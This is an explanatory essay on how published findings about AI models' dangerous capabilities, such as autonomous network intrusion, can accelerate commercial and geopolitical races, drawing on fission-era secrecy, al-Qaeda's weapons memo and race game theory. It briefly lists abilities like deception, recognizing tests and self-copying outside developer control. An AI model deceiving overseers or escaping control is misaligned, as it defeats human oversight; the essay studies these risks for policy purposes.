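# How findings about dangerous AI capabilities can speed up AI races and serve as marketing

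## What a capability warning tells its different audiences

A dangerous-capability finding is a published result showing that an AI model can, or nearly can, do something that could cause serious harm. Companies, independent testers and government institutes publish these findings as warnings, so that developers add safeguards, officials prepare, and people who run vulnerable computers fix them. But customers, investors, rival companies and foreign states read the same results, and some respond by buying, funding or building more powerful AI. People who work on AI policy disagree about how often that response does more harm than the warning does good.

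In a hypothetical case, a company has its new model search widely used software for security flaws. The model finds thirty serious, previously unreported flaws and writes working attack code for ten of them. The company publishes the result on the day it releases the model. A regulator reads it, tells hospitals and power companies to update their systems, and asks whether the model should be available to everyone. The head of security at a bank asks for a price, because the model could find flaws in the bank's software before a thief does. An investor with no interest in software flaws sees that the company's model can do difficult, well-paid work. Engineers at a rival laboratory learn that such a model is possible and that theirs is behind. A foreign intelligence service concludes that its networks are exposed and that it wants a similar model for itself.

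### Who publishes such findings, and what for

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built. Both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The article cautions that the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of a jump in ability, but much weaker evidence about what a member of the public could do to a defended company.

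Besides hacking, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists eight other dangerous abilities: deception, persuasion, political strategy, helping people acquire weapons, long-range planning, building new AI systems, recognizing when it is being tested, and spreading copies of itself outside its developer's control. The paper defines extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable political disruption. It argues that test results should inform whether developers train a model further, whether they release it, how they secure it, and what they tell outsiders. It also recommends delaying or pausing a training run if the results are worrying enough.

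Companies publish findings in system cards, technical reports that accompany a model's release. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated their overall cyber abilities the strongest of any model it had released. A company's own staff have the deepest access to its models and the most to gain from how the results look. Independent evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, have less at stake commercially, but they need the company's permission to test before release. Some now get days rather than the weeks they once had, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told the outlet that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." Government institutes form a third group, and they also test other countries' models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI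 Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published in July 2026, reports a joint British and American test of a Chinese model.

All three groups are better at proving that an ability exists than that it does not. If a model completes a task once, it can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the testers used poor methods. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in one benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) likewise builds its mathematical model of testing around a lower bound on what the most advanced systems can do. A positive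 finding is therefore unusually firm evidence. Barnett and Thiergart value such findings partly because they give people who argue about regulation a shared point of reference, but the findings also give one to people who argue about where to invest.

### Four channels of side effect

Sales are the easiest channel to see because the warning and the offer often appear on the same page. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a launch announcement of 9 June, Anthropic cautioned that Fable 5 without safeguards could be misused "to cause serious damage." It also described Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of cyber defenders, as having "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world." The announcement listed a price of $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens. This need not be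 a deliberate sales tactic, since a bank that wants its software checked and a regulator who wants that software protected both need to know what the model can do.

Some critics see the warnings themselves as advertising. A Quanta Magazine (2026) essay pointed out that system cards look like compulsory safety disclosures but are voluntary, and suggested that a frightening story is better advertising than any a company could buy. Yet fear can also drive customers away. Airlines keep the word "safety" out of their marketing because it reminds passengers of crashes, Fortune (2026) observed, and Anthropic's constant talk of safety may make the whole AI industry look unsafe. A year earlier, after Anthropic disclosed alarming behaviour in its Claude Opus 4 model, Fortune (2025) raised the concern that the backlash would teach other companies to disclose less. It noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1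 without a system card and that Google had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. If warnings reliably raised sales, companies would be unlikely to delay or omit them. The effect probably differs by buyer, since a security department may pay more for a model that frightens the general public.

A capability warning can attract investment even from people who never think about the danger. Shevlane and colleagues noted that results on dangerous capabilities often correlate with a model's general ability. An investor can therefore read a hacking score as a rough measure of how good the model is at software, or at long and complicated work of any kind. The resulting investment pays for chips and researchers, which bring the next model sooner.

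A capability warning may lead rival companies to rush. A laboratory that sees a competitor's result before release learns that a better product is coming, and may release its own sooner with less testing. One that discovers it has fallen behind may cut back on safety to catch up. Formal models of AI races can be used to work out when such knowledge makes matters worse, but Shevlane and colleagues already thought the risk serious enough to propose a reporting rule. Developers would promptly tell each other about unexpected misbehaviour in their models. For dangerous abilities, they would report only that a model had crossed some high threshold, and leave further detail until release. The rule keeps part of the warning, but the lost detail would make it harder to prepare a specific defence.

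The same paragraph of a company's report can also start competition between states. Shevlane and colleagues feared that published results could spur governments to invest in weapons programmes, cyber-offensive work or digital repression. Governments do read these results. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, a notice from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, repeated Anthropic's statement that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks. The notice had a defensive purpose, but a government with other aims could act on the same statement and would be less likely to disclose its response.

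### Possibility, method and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced terms for these effects before modern language models existed. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper leaves aside harm from lies and mistakes. It then sorts the hazards by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable reader can work out the rest.

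An attention hazard requires no new information. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces an enormous search, and anyone who points out the most promising ways shortens it. Careful defenders are especially likely to do this, because a good list of their worst vulnerabilities is also a good list of targets. In the invented case, spies and criminals had surely heard that AI might help with hacking, but the publication raises its priority among the things they could try next month.

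Bostrom's other categories fit the commercial channels. A signaling hazard arises when a message reveals something about its sender. A developer that warns its model is dangerous also reveals that it can build a model this strong, and investors and rivals may care more about that ability than about the danger. An evocation hazard arises when a vivid account provokes reactions that a dry one would not. Here the aims of a warning conflict. Shevlane and colleagues recommended engaging demonstrations for policymakers and the public, because a table of scores persuades few people, but the same demonstrations can also impress venture capitalists.

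For anyone deciding what to publish, the most useful distinction is between knowing that something is possible and knowing how to do it. The first can matter a great deal by itself. Suppose a rival laboratory thinks a flaw-finding model would be worth 10 million dollars and cost 3 million to build, and gives the project a one in five chance of working. The expected return is 0.2 × 10 = 2 million, less than the cost, so the laboratory doesn't build it. When another company publishes a success, the laboratory raises its estimate to 0.8, expects 8 million, and starts work, though it has learned no technical detail. If its original estimate had been 0.7, it would already have been building the model, and the publication would at most have given it a reason to hurry. How much a bare result speeds up development therefore depends on what its readers already believed. Many AI developers expect larger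 models to gain such abilities anyway, so a success surprises them less than the first atomic bomb surprised most governments.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sketched how the skill needed to reproduce a capability falls as researchers share more about it, and asked how much skill and computing someone would still need after seeing, for example, the pseudocode or the full code. Shevlane and colleagues identified three things besides results that testers produce and that could help an imitator: the test questions, on which someone could train a model; the techniques for drawing out a hidden ability; and any model that researchers deliberately trained to be dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise treats ways of eliciting more dangerous abilities as possibly too sensitive to share. According to *Which Information should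 the UK and US AISI share* (2025), sharing detailed methods between allied governments would help more institutes run tests, but the methods could help malicious users if they leaked. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that a good quantitative test lets anyone trying to build the capability measure their progress.

Redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication, works fairly well for hiding methods. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests it for transcripts that might contain hazardous detail. But redaction can't hide that a capability is possible, because the warning has to state that conclusion. Total silence has drawbacks too. Bostrom cautioned that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices it infers that the secret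 is valuable. He also thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of the information are so much larger, though his paper doesn't specify which cases.

### What would count as evidence of acceleration

These are effects a publication could have. Showing that one did accelerate AI, meaning that capabilities arrived earlier than they otherwise would have, requires a comparison with what would have happened if the finding had stayed private or come out in another form. Nobody can observe that directly. A workable substitute is a dated change in someone's spending, plans or releases that followed the publication and was plausibly caused by it, not by other news. A laboratory's memo moving a release forward and citing the finding would be good evidence, while continued growth in a budget that was already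 growing would be almost none.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. When a company puts a warning, benchmark scores, customer stories and a price into one announcement, investors may be responding to any of them. A government institute's report on a model already in public use is a cleaner case because the product news is older. Researchers also need to know when rivals' projects began. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that Claude Mythos was not an isolated breakthrough, because OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and China's 360 Digital Security Group had reported significant progress on its own flaw-finding system. If that work was well under way before Anthropic published anything, the publication can have changed its timing only a little. But a competitor's news can also lead a company to announce old work sooner without speeding up the work itself.

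How fast others catch up gives another, less direct clue. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, matched the cyber performance of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This seems to limit how much time the world could lose to a warning, because a publication can hardly bring imitators forward by two years if they are only half a year behind anyway. But companies were already publishing their findings when the gap was measured, so it might have been wider had they kept quiet.

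Claims that a warning helped have to pass the same test. In April 2026 the British government sent business leaders an open letter about AI cyber threats, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The letter followed announcements about new models' ability to find weak defences, and came shortly after the AI Security Institute found that Mythos was substantially better at attack than anything it had tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result in December. Both responses are dated and clearly connected to the findings, but they are only advice, and the risk falls when companies act on it.

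### Profit, truth and sincerity

A company can gain from warning about its model's capabilities, just as a locksmith can gain from telling a householder that the back door is easy to force. That gain is a reason to give the company's unsupported word less weight, because the company might have made the claim whether or not it was true, but the gain is no evidence that the claim is false. The claim has to be checked, and sometimes the check goes against the company. The Quanta Magazine essay says that OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included a much-repeated story about the model's behaviour but left out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender complaining of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power." Her complaint is related to what critics call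 criti-hype, warnings that spread inflated claims about a technology. She objects to the lack of substantiation, which outside tests can provide for individual claims.

Profiting from a warning also doesn't show whether a company is sincere, since people often believe claims that make them money. Better evidence would be internal records showing that executives privately thought the danger imaginary, or sacrifices they made because they thought it real. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 passed some queries to a weaker model and sometimes caught harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The safeguards are only modest evidence of sincerity, because the inconvenience to paying customers was small and visible caution can itself be good publicity.

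The complaint about racing applies even to warnings that are proven honest. A sincere, accurate warning can lead investors and rival laboratories to pursue the capability just as a cynical one can, and its accuracy gives them better reason to do so.

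## Precedents from weapons history: uranium papers and al-Qaeda's weapons programme

In the spring of 1939 a few physicists tried to stop their colleagues from publishing results that pointed towards an atomic bomb. They failed at first but largely succeeded a year later. Many of their letters, cables and secret reports survive, so historians can trace the effects of both the publications and the later silence. The evidence about al-Qaeda's interest in chemical and biological weapons is thinner, and much of it comes from a stolen computer.

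### Szilard's plan to withhold fission results

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about such a bomb since 1933, when he first thought of a chain reaction. In such a reaction, a particle hits an atom's nucleus and knocks out two more particles, which then hit other nuclei. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Britain's leading physicists thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected that he was after money, because he had patented it.

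In January 1939, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported that neutrons could split uranium. Each split released a great deal of energy, but a chain reaction would be possible only if it also released enough new neutrons. Szilard, by now in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to help keep the work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

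On 2 February Szilard wrote tentatively to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", but called his letter a precaution and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. He sent no cable for eight weeks. Meanwhile Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments and didn't mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect him to publish.

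In mid-March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski announced in *Nature* that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They had sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal to hold them back. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released, the number that mattered most.

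On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a fuller plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists backed it, the editor of the *Physical Review* was helping, and Niels Bohr went along although he doubted that anyone could keep the secret. Joliot called the proposal very reasonable but too late, since an American news service had already reported similar work in February. Szilard pointed out that the report concerned a different, harmless kind of neutron, but Joliot cabled back that he would publish anyway.

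Joliot explained his decision in a letter later that month. He wrote that people Szilard had not reached were also working on the problem, and that newspapers had already described the energy it might release. He agreed with the principle of a pact but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. He gave no other reasons, but according to Weart, his colleagues later recalled some, including the fear that a rival would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power. Competition helped to defeat the agreement even though these men were as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard was.

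### What the French papers set off

The second French note, published in *Nature* on 22 April, put the number of neutrons per split at between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, so the error made a chain reaction look more likely than it was. The Columbia group's estimate of about two had made one look barely possible. Weart credits the note with starting official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

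In Germany, military interest in fission followed published research. After Joliot's March report, the head of the army's weapons research told his staff to collect everything published on fission, according to Popp and de Klerk (2023) in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*. On 24 April, Paul Harteck, a Hamburg chemist who advised the army on explosives, and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about a possible new explosive. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, quotes their prediction that the first country to use it would have "an unsurpassable advantage over the others."

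Even so, the French papers probably sped up the German project very little. Georg Joos, a Göttingen physicist, also warned the education ministry that April, and *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Kant, 2002) traces his warning to a colleague's talk. Harteck said in 1967 that he had approached the War Office because it had money and pure science had none. He did not get a positive answer until 22 August. By then Siegfried Flügge, of Hahn's institute, had published an article on using nuclear energy, and Kant dates the army's decision to take uranium seriously to the weeks after that article. Germans had discovered fission, and any nuclear physicist who read the earliest papers could see its explosive potential, as The New York Review of Books observed. Since the army took four months to answer Harteck's letter, getting the news a few weeks later would hardly have delayed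 the project.

The German project also stayed small. Popp and de Klerk count fewer than a hundred workers and a total cost of about 2 million dollars, a thousandth of what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme. They argue that the German scientists deliberately held back, though historians have long disagreed about this. But the Americans could not see how little Germany was doing, and their fear of a German bomb had far larger consequences than the German project itself. According to Karlsch and Walker (2005), when the Manhattan Project began in 1941, its scientists were motivated mainly by the possibility that they were in a race with German colleagues. Open publication had let physicists on each side know roughly what the other side knew, but not what either government was doing about it.

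### American silence and Flerov's letter

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but the Americans carried on. Szilard held back one of his papers in February 1940 and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis. The government's uranium committee would do nothing, though an admiral who sat in on a meeting suggested that the physicists censor themselves. They did so only after two Berkeley physicists published a result in June without noticing its relevance to a bomb, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee let harmless papers through and circulated the rest privately, promising their authors credit later.

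The best evidence that secrecy helped comes from a measurement withheld in 1940. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it would work well in a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding the result, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked him to keep it quiet. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Kant gives other reasons for the Germans' choice, including Werner Heisenberg's calculation that a graphite reactor would have to be much bigger. Publishing the American result might have corrected the Germans' error, but it would not have removed the other obstacles.

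Withholding fission papers also gave the Soviets evidence of a secret bomb project. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, looked through foreign journals and saw that articles on fission had disappeared. He correctly concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He had a personal reason to notice, since he and Konstantin Petrzhak had made an important discovery about fission in 1940 and no American had responded to it. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, an associate of the Soviet project's scientific director Igor Kurchatov, as saying that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that America was building a bomb.

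In 1941 and 1942 Flerov wrote letters to Kurchatov, to the government's science representative Sergei Kaftanov, and to Stalin. He told Kaftanov that the first state to build a nuclear bomb could dictate its terms to the world, according to Nauka-Pobeda, a Russian site about wartime scientists. Harteck and Groth had used published papers to make nearly the same argument to the German army three years earlier, whereas Flerov based his on the absence of such papers.

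The evidence that Stalin read Flerov's letter and ordered a bomb in response is weaker than popular accounts often suggest. Only Kaftanov and Kurchatov confirmed that they had received letters, according to Nauka-Pobeda. Kaftanov and the physicist Abram Ioffe proposed new research in September 1942, and Stalin authorised it the same month, so Flerov may well have helped. But Soviet spies had been reporting on large British and American projects since shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, and Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's interest to those reports. Stalin made the bomb a high industrial priority only after Hiroshima, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. If American journals had kept printing harmless fission papers as cover, Flerov would have had less to notice, but the spies would have reported the same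 projects.

Published research had not persuaded the Soviet government to start a military uranium programme either. The scientist V.A. Maslov urged one in February 1941, citing recent work, most of it from abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Later, the American silence did not lead everyone to Flerov's conclusion. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (Restricted Data, 2013) examines a transcript in which captured German physicists try to recall any hint of Allied work. They remembered only scraps from 1940, such as a letter from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes with General Electric.

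Publication and silence can each alert a rival, but in both countries they mainly led scientists to write letters. It took much more than a letter to start a large programme. The Soviet Union did so only after receiving intelligence reports and, finally, seeing an atomic bomb destroy Hiroshima.

### Al-Qaeda's memo of April 1999

After Kabul fell in November 2001, *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers there for $1,100. Someone had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell, according to a summary by ArtsJournal (2004) of Cullison's article in *The Atlantic*. One, used mainly by Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, held nearly a thousand text documents. The *Journal* reported that US officials had confirmed the files were authentic, according to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*.

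The files included a memo about chemical and biological weapons, dated 15 April 1999, from al-Zawahiri to Mohammed Atef, the group's military commander. Al-Zawahiri wrote that his side had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". Its enemies, he explained, kept worrying aloud that people could make such weapons simply, from materials that were easy to get.

Direct evidence of what Bostrom called an attention hazard is rare, and here a hostile reader privately credited the warnings with giving him the idea. But this is one man's remark to a colleague he may have been trying to persuade. He can hardly have meant it literally, because the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway four years earlier, and the attack made news worldwide. More likely, al-Qaeda already knew that such weapons existed, and the constant alarm led it to give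 them higher priority.

The computer held memos on al-Qaeda's chemical and biological weapons programme, the Taipei Times (2002) reported. The group's leadership never carried out a chemical, biological or nuclear attack, and its deadliest attack, in September 2001, used hijacked airliners. Its in-house weapons researcher, Abu Khabab al-Masri, knew so little about nuclear weapons that he asked his superiors whether Pakistani contacts could supply more information, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. *al-Qaeda's TPS Reports*, a blog post that quotes Cullison's article, describes an organisation short of money, troubled by infighting and without state backers.

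The warnings had given al-Qaeda a motive, but the group still lacked the staff, equipment and money to make the weapons. The warnings had also overstated how easy the weapons were to make. They may even have done some accidental good by drawing effort away from the bombs and guns the group already knew how to use. Officials could not responsibly rely on that, because a richer or more skilled group might have read the same warnings and succeeded.

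### Who can act on news about AI

Many people read the uranium papers, but only a government could build a bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about 2 billion dollars, and a physicist who grasped the danger had to convince officials who might take months to reply. Building a frontier model is also very expensive, but the companies most likely to respond to a rival's result already have the researchers, the chips and a model in training. Their executives can change a release date within days. Small effects on timing are therefore more plausible now than in 1939.

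People who want to misuse AI don't have to build it. Al-Qaeda made little progress partly because it lacked expertise, some of which a capable model could supply. A warning that points such people to a new use of an existing model could therefore matter more than the 1999 alarm did. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests or close accounts, while Joliot could not take back his findings once *Nature* had published them. A developer loses most of that control once it lets people download a model.

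In 1939 physicists were waiting for a measurement that few laboratories could make. AI abilities, by contrast, usually improve gradually, and any rival can pay to test a model once it is on sale. Secrecy about a released model's abilities therefore hides little from a competent rival. It can hide more about an unreleased model, although experts may notice, as Flerov did, when a laboratory suddenly stops reporting on a subject. Some publishers now disclose only part of what they find, as METR did in November 2026 when it released a conclusion about Anthropic without most of the evidence. Joliot's objection would apply to any wider pact to withhold results, because the pact would have to include every laboratory likely to do the work, and some of today's leading laboratories are in countries whose governments treat each other as rivals.

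## When knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous

A laboratory that learns how capable its rival is may cut back on safety to catch up, or it may see that it can't win and stop trying. Researchers have used game theory to work out when each response is more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model and concludes that the danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. In later models, this holds only under certain conditions.

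### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the safety levels the other teams chose.

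A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much the team minds a rival winning. At enmity 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The higher the maximum skill level, μ, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which is enough to overcome any skill deficit when μ is 1, but often not when μ is 5.

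### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. The laggard therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

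s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to 1. If it tried to be any safer, the laggard would reduce its own safety and overtake it.

With a capability gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without giving the laggard a reason to compete, so the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. With enmity of 0.5, the limit rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3, but would get only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 by letting the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.4, the laggard gets 0.2 either way.

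If the teams are equally capable, they take no precautions. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or capability on these scales. But the formula shows that a report that reveals two laboratories to be close in capability should worry people more than one that reveals a large gap.

### What a team learns from silence

Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Two teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But half the time the team would have won anyway, and the cut only adds ε to the risk. The expected gain, εes/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/2, when s = μ/(2e), again capped at 1.

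If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), up to 1, where e is the enmity between the teams. The reasoning is simplest at enmity 1, when a team gets nothing unless it wins and its AI works. The team then maximizes its safety, s, times its chance of winning. If its rival follows the same rule, that chance is proportional to the team's score, c − s, so the team maximizes s × (c − s) by choosing s = c/2. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they would almost certainly lose if they were careful.

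Averaged over all the capabilities two teams might have, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Teams know neither capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest state, but a company can't create it by withholding a report, because its rivals still know what their own models can do. Withholding it only keeps them from learning the company's capability too. At enmity 1 and μ of 2, that lowers the risk from 42% to 33%. At enmity 0.5 and μ of 1, it raises the risk from 42% to 56%, because weak teams keep taking risks in races they would have given up if they had known how far behind they were.

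When skill matters a great deal, a race is more dangerous if the teams know each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, the risk is high only when both are weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ², where μ measures how much skill matters. If both capabilities are known, the risk is high whenever the teams are close, which becomes less likely only in proportion to 1/μ.

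More competitors usually increase the risk. With enmity 1, μ of 1 and public capabilities, it rises from 67% for two teams to 83% for five. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the model a promise by firms to share any enormous profits, which should make losing the race less painful.

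### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, even by a thousandth of a point. Research is rarely that predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave luck a role by letting the chance of winning rise gradually with a state's lead in score:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)).

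The number m measures decisiveness, or how strongly a lead determines who wins. When m is 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

Luck makes the biggest difference when states know they are equal. Cutting safety by ε now raises a state's chance of winning by only mε/4, and winning is worth e × s more than losing. The state still loses ε in the half of cases it would have won. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/(m × e), with s capped at 1. At enmity 1, two equal states are completely safe when m is 2 or less. They choose safety of 0.5 when m is 4 and 0.2 when m is 10. In the 2013 model, they would take no precautions. For the earlier pair with a gap of 0.2 and enmity 1, the risk of disaster falls from 80% to about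 76% when m is 10 and 58% when m is 5.

Decisiveness also changes which kind of information is most dangerous. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain that when decisiveness is low, the race is perfectly safe whatever the states know, because cutting corners hardly improves their chances. Private information is the most dangerous at middling levels of decisiveness, and public information is the most dangerous at high levels. In their simulated example, with μ of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the change from private to public comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

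As decisiveness falls, close rivals who know each other's capabilities quickly become careful, because cutting corners no longer makes a win likely. Weak states that don't know their rivals' capabilities become careful much more slowly. Even in very decisive races, openness may add little danger. When the higher score always wins, the 2013 formulas give almost the same risk for private and public information at these settings, about 49%.

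Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the loser's safety, since a state that is behind can cause an accident while testing. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions while they still slow it down, so it takes fewer. Both states choose half the safety they otherwise would, unless they had safety to spare, if nobody knows any capabilities, enmity is 1, and the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's. Counting the loser's safety fits AI better than the original rule, because the second-best model can also help someone build a weapon.

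The paper illustrates its results with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. America built missiles quickly, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The paper argues that the Americans took risks because they wrongly thought they were behind. Its example of public information between close rivals is the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, after which President Eisenhower gave priority to America's delayed satellite project. Both cases show governments speeding up, but neither shows how much safety they gave up. The missile build-up was also largely a contest over numbers, which the paper distinguishes from races to invent a new technology.

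Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. The AI Security Institute's finding that downloadable models catch up on hacking within months suggests that a lead in that skill doesn't last, which would make the race less decisive. But if a leading company can use its models to speed up its own research, a small lead could grow, making the race more decisive than the ranking of released models suggests. A laboratory decides how many corners to cut based on how decisive it thinks the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can therefore add to the danger. A frightening test result could have the same effect if readers take it as a sign that whoever is ahead will soon be out of reach.

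They also note that leading laboratories regularly publish capability results yet still invest heavily in safety, contrary to the 2013 model's predictions. This is only weak evidence, because nobody knows how much those laboratories would spend on safety if they had no rivals.

### Warnings also change the cost of disaster

In both models, public information is about who is ahead, but a dangerous-capability finding is also evidence of how bad a disaster could be. In the 2013 model, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at enmity 1 it is no worse than losing. If both teams instead valued it at −1, the laggard would have more to lose by cutting corners, and the leader could maintain safety of 2Δ/e, twice the previous level. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity 1, the risk would fall from 80% to 60%. A convincing warning could therefore make a race safer even if it also revealed that the rivals were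 closer than they had thought.

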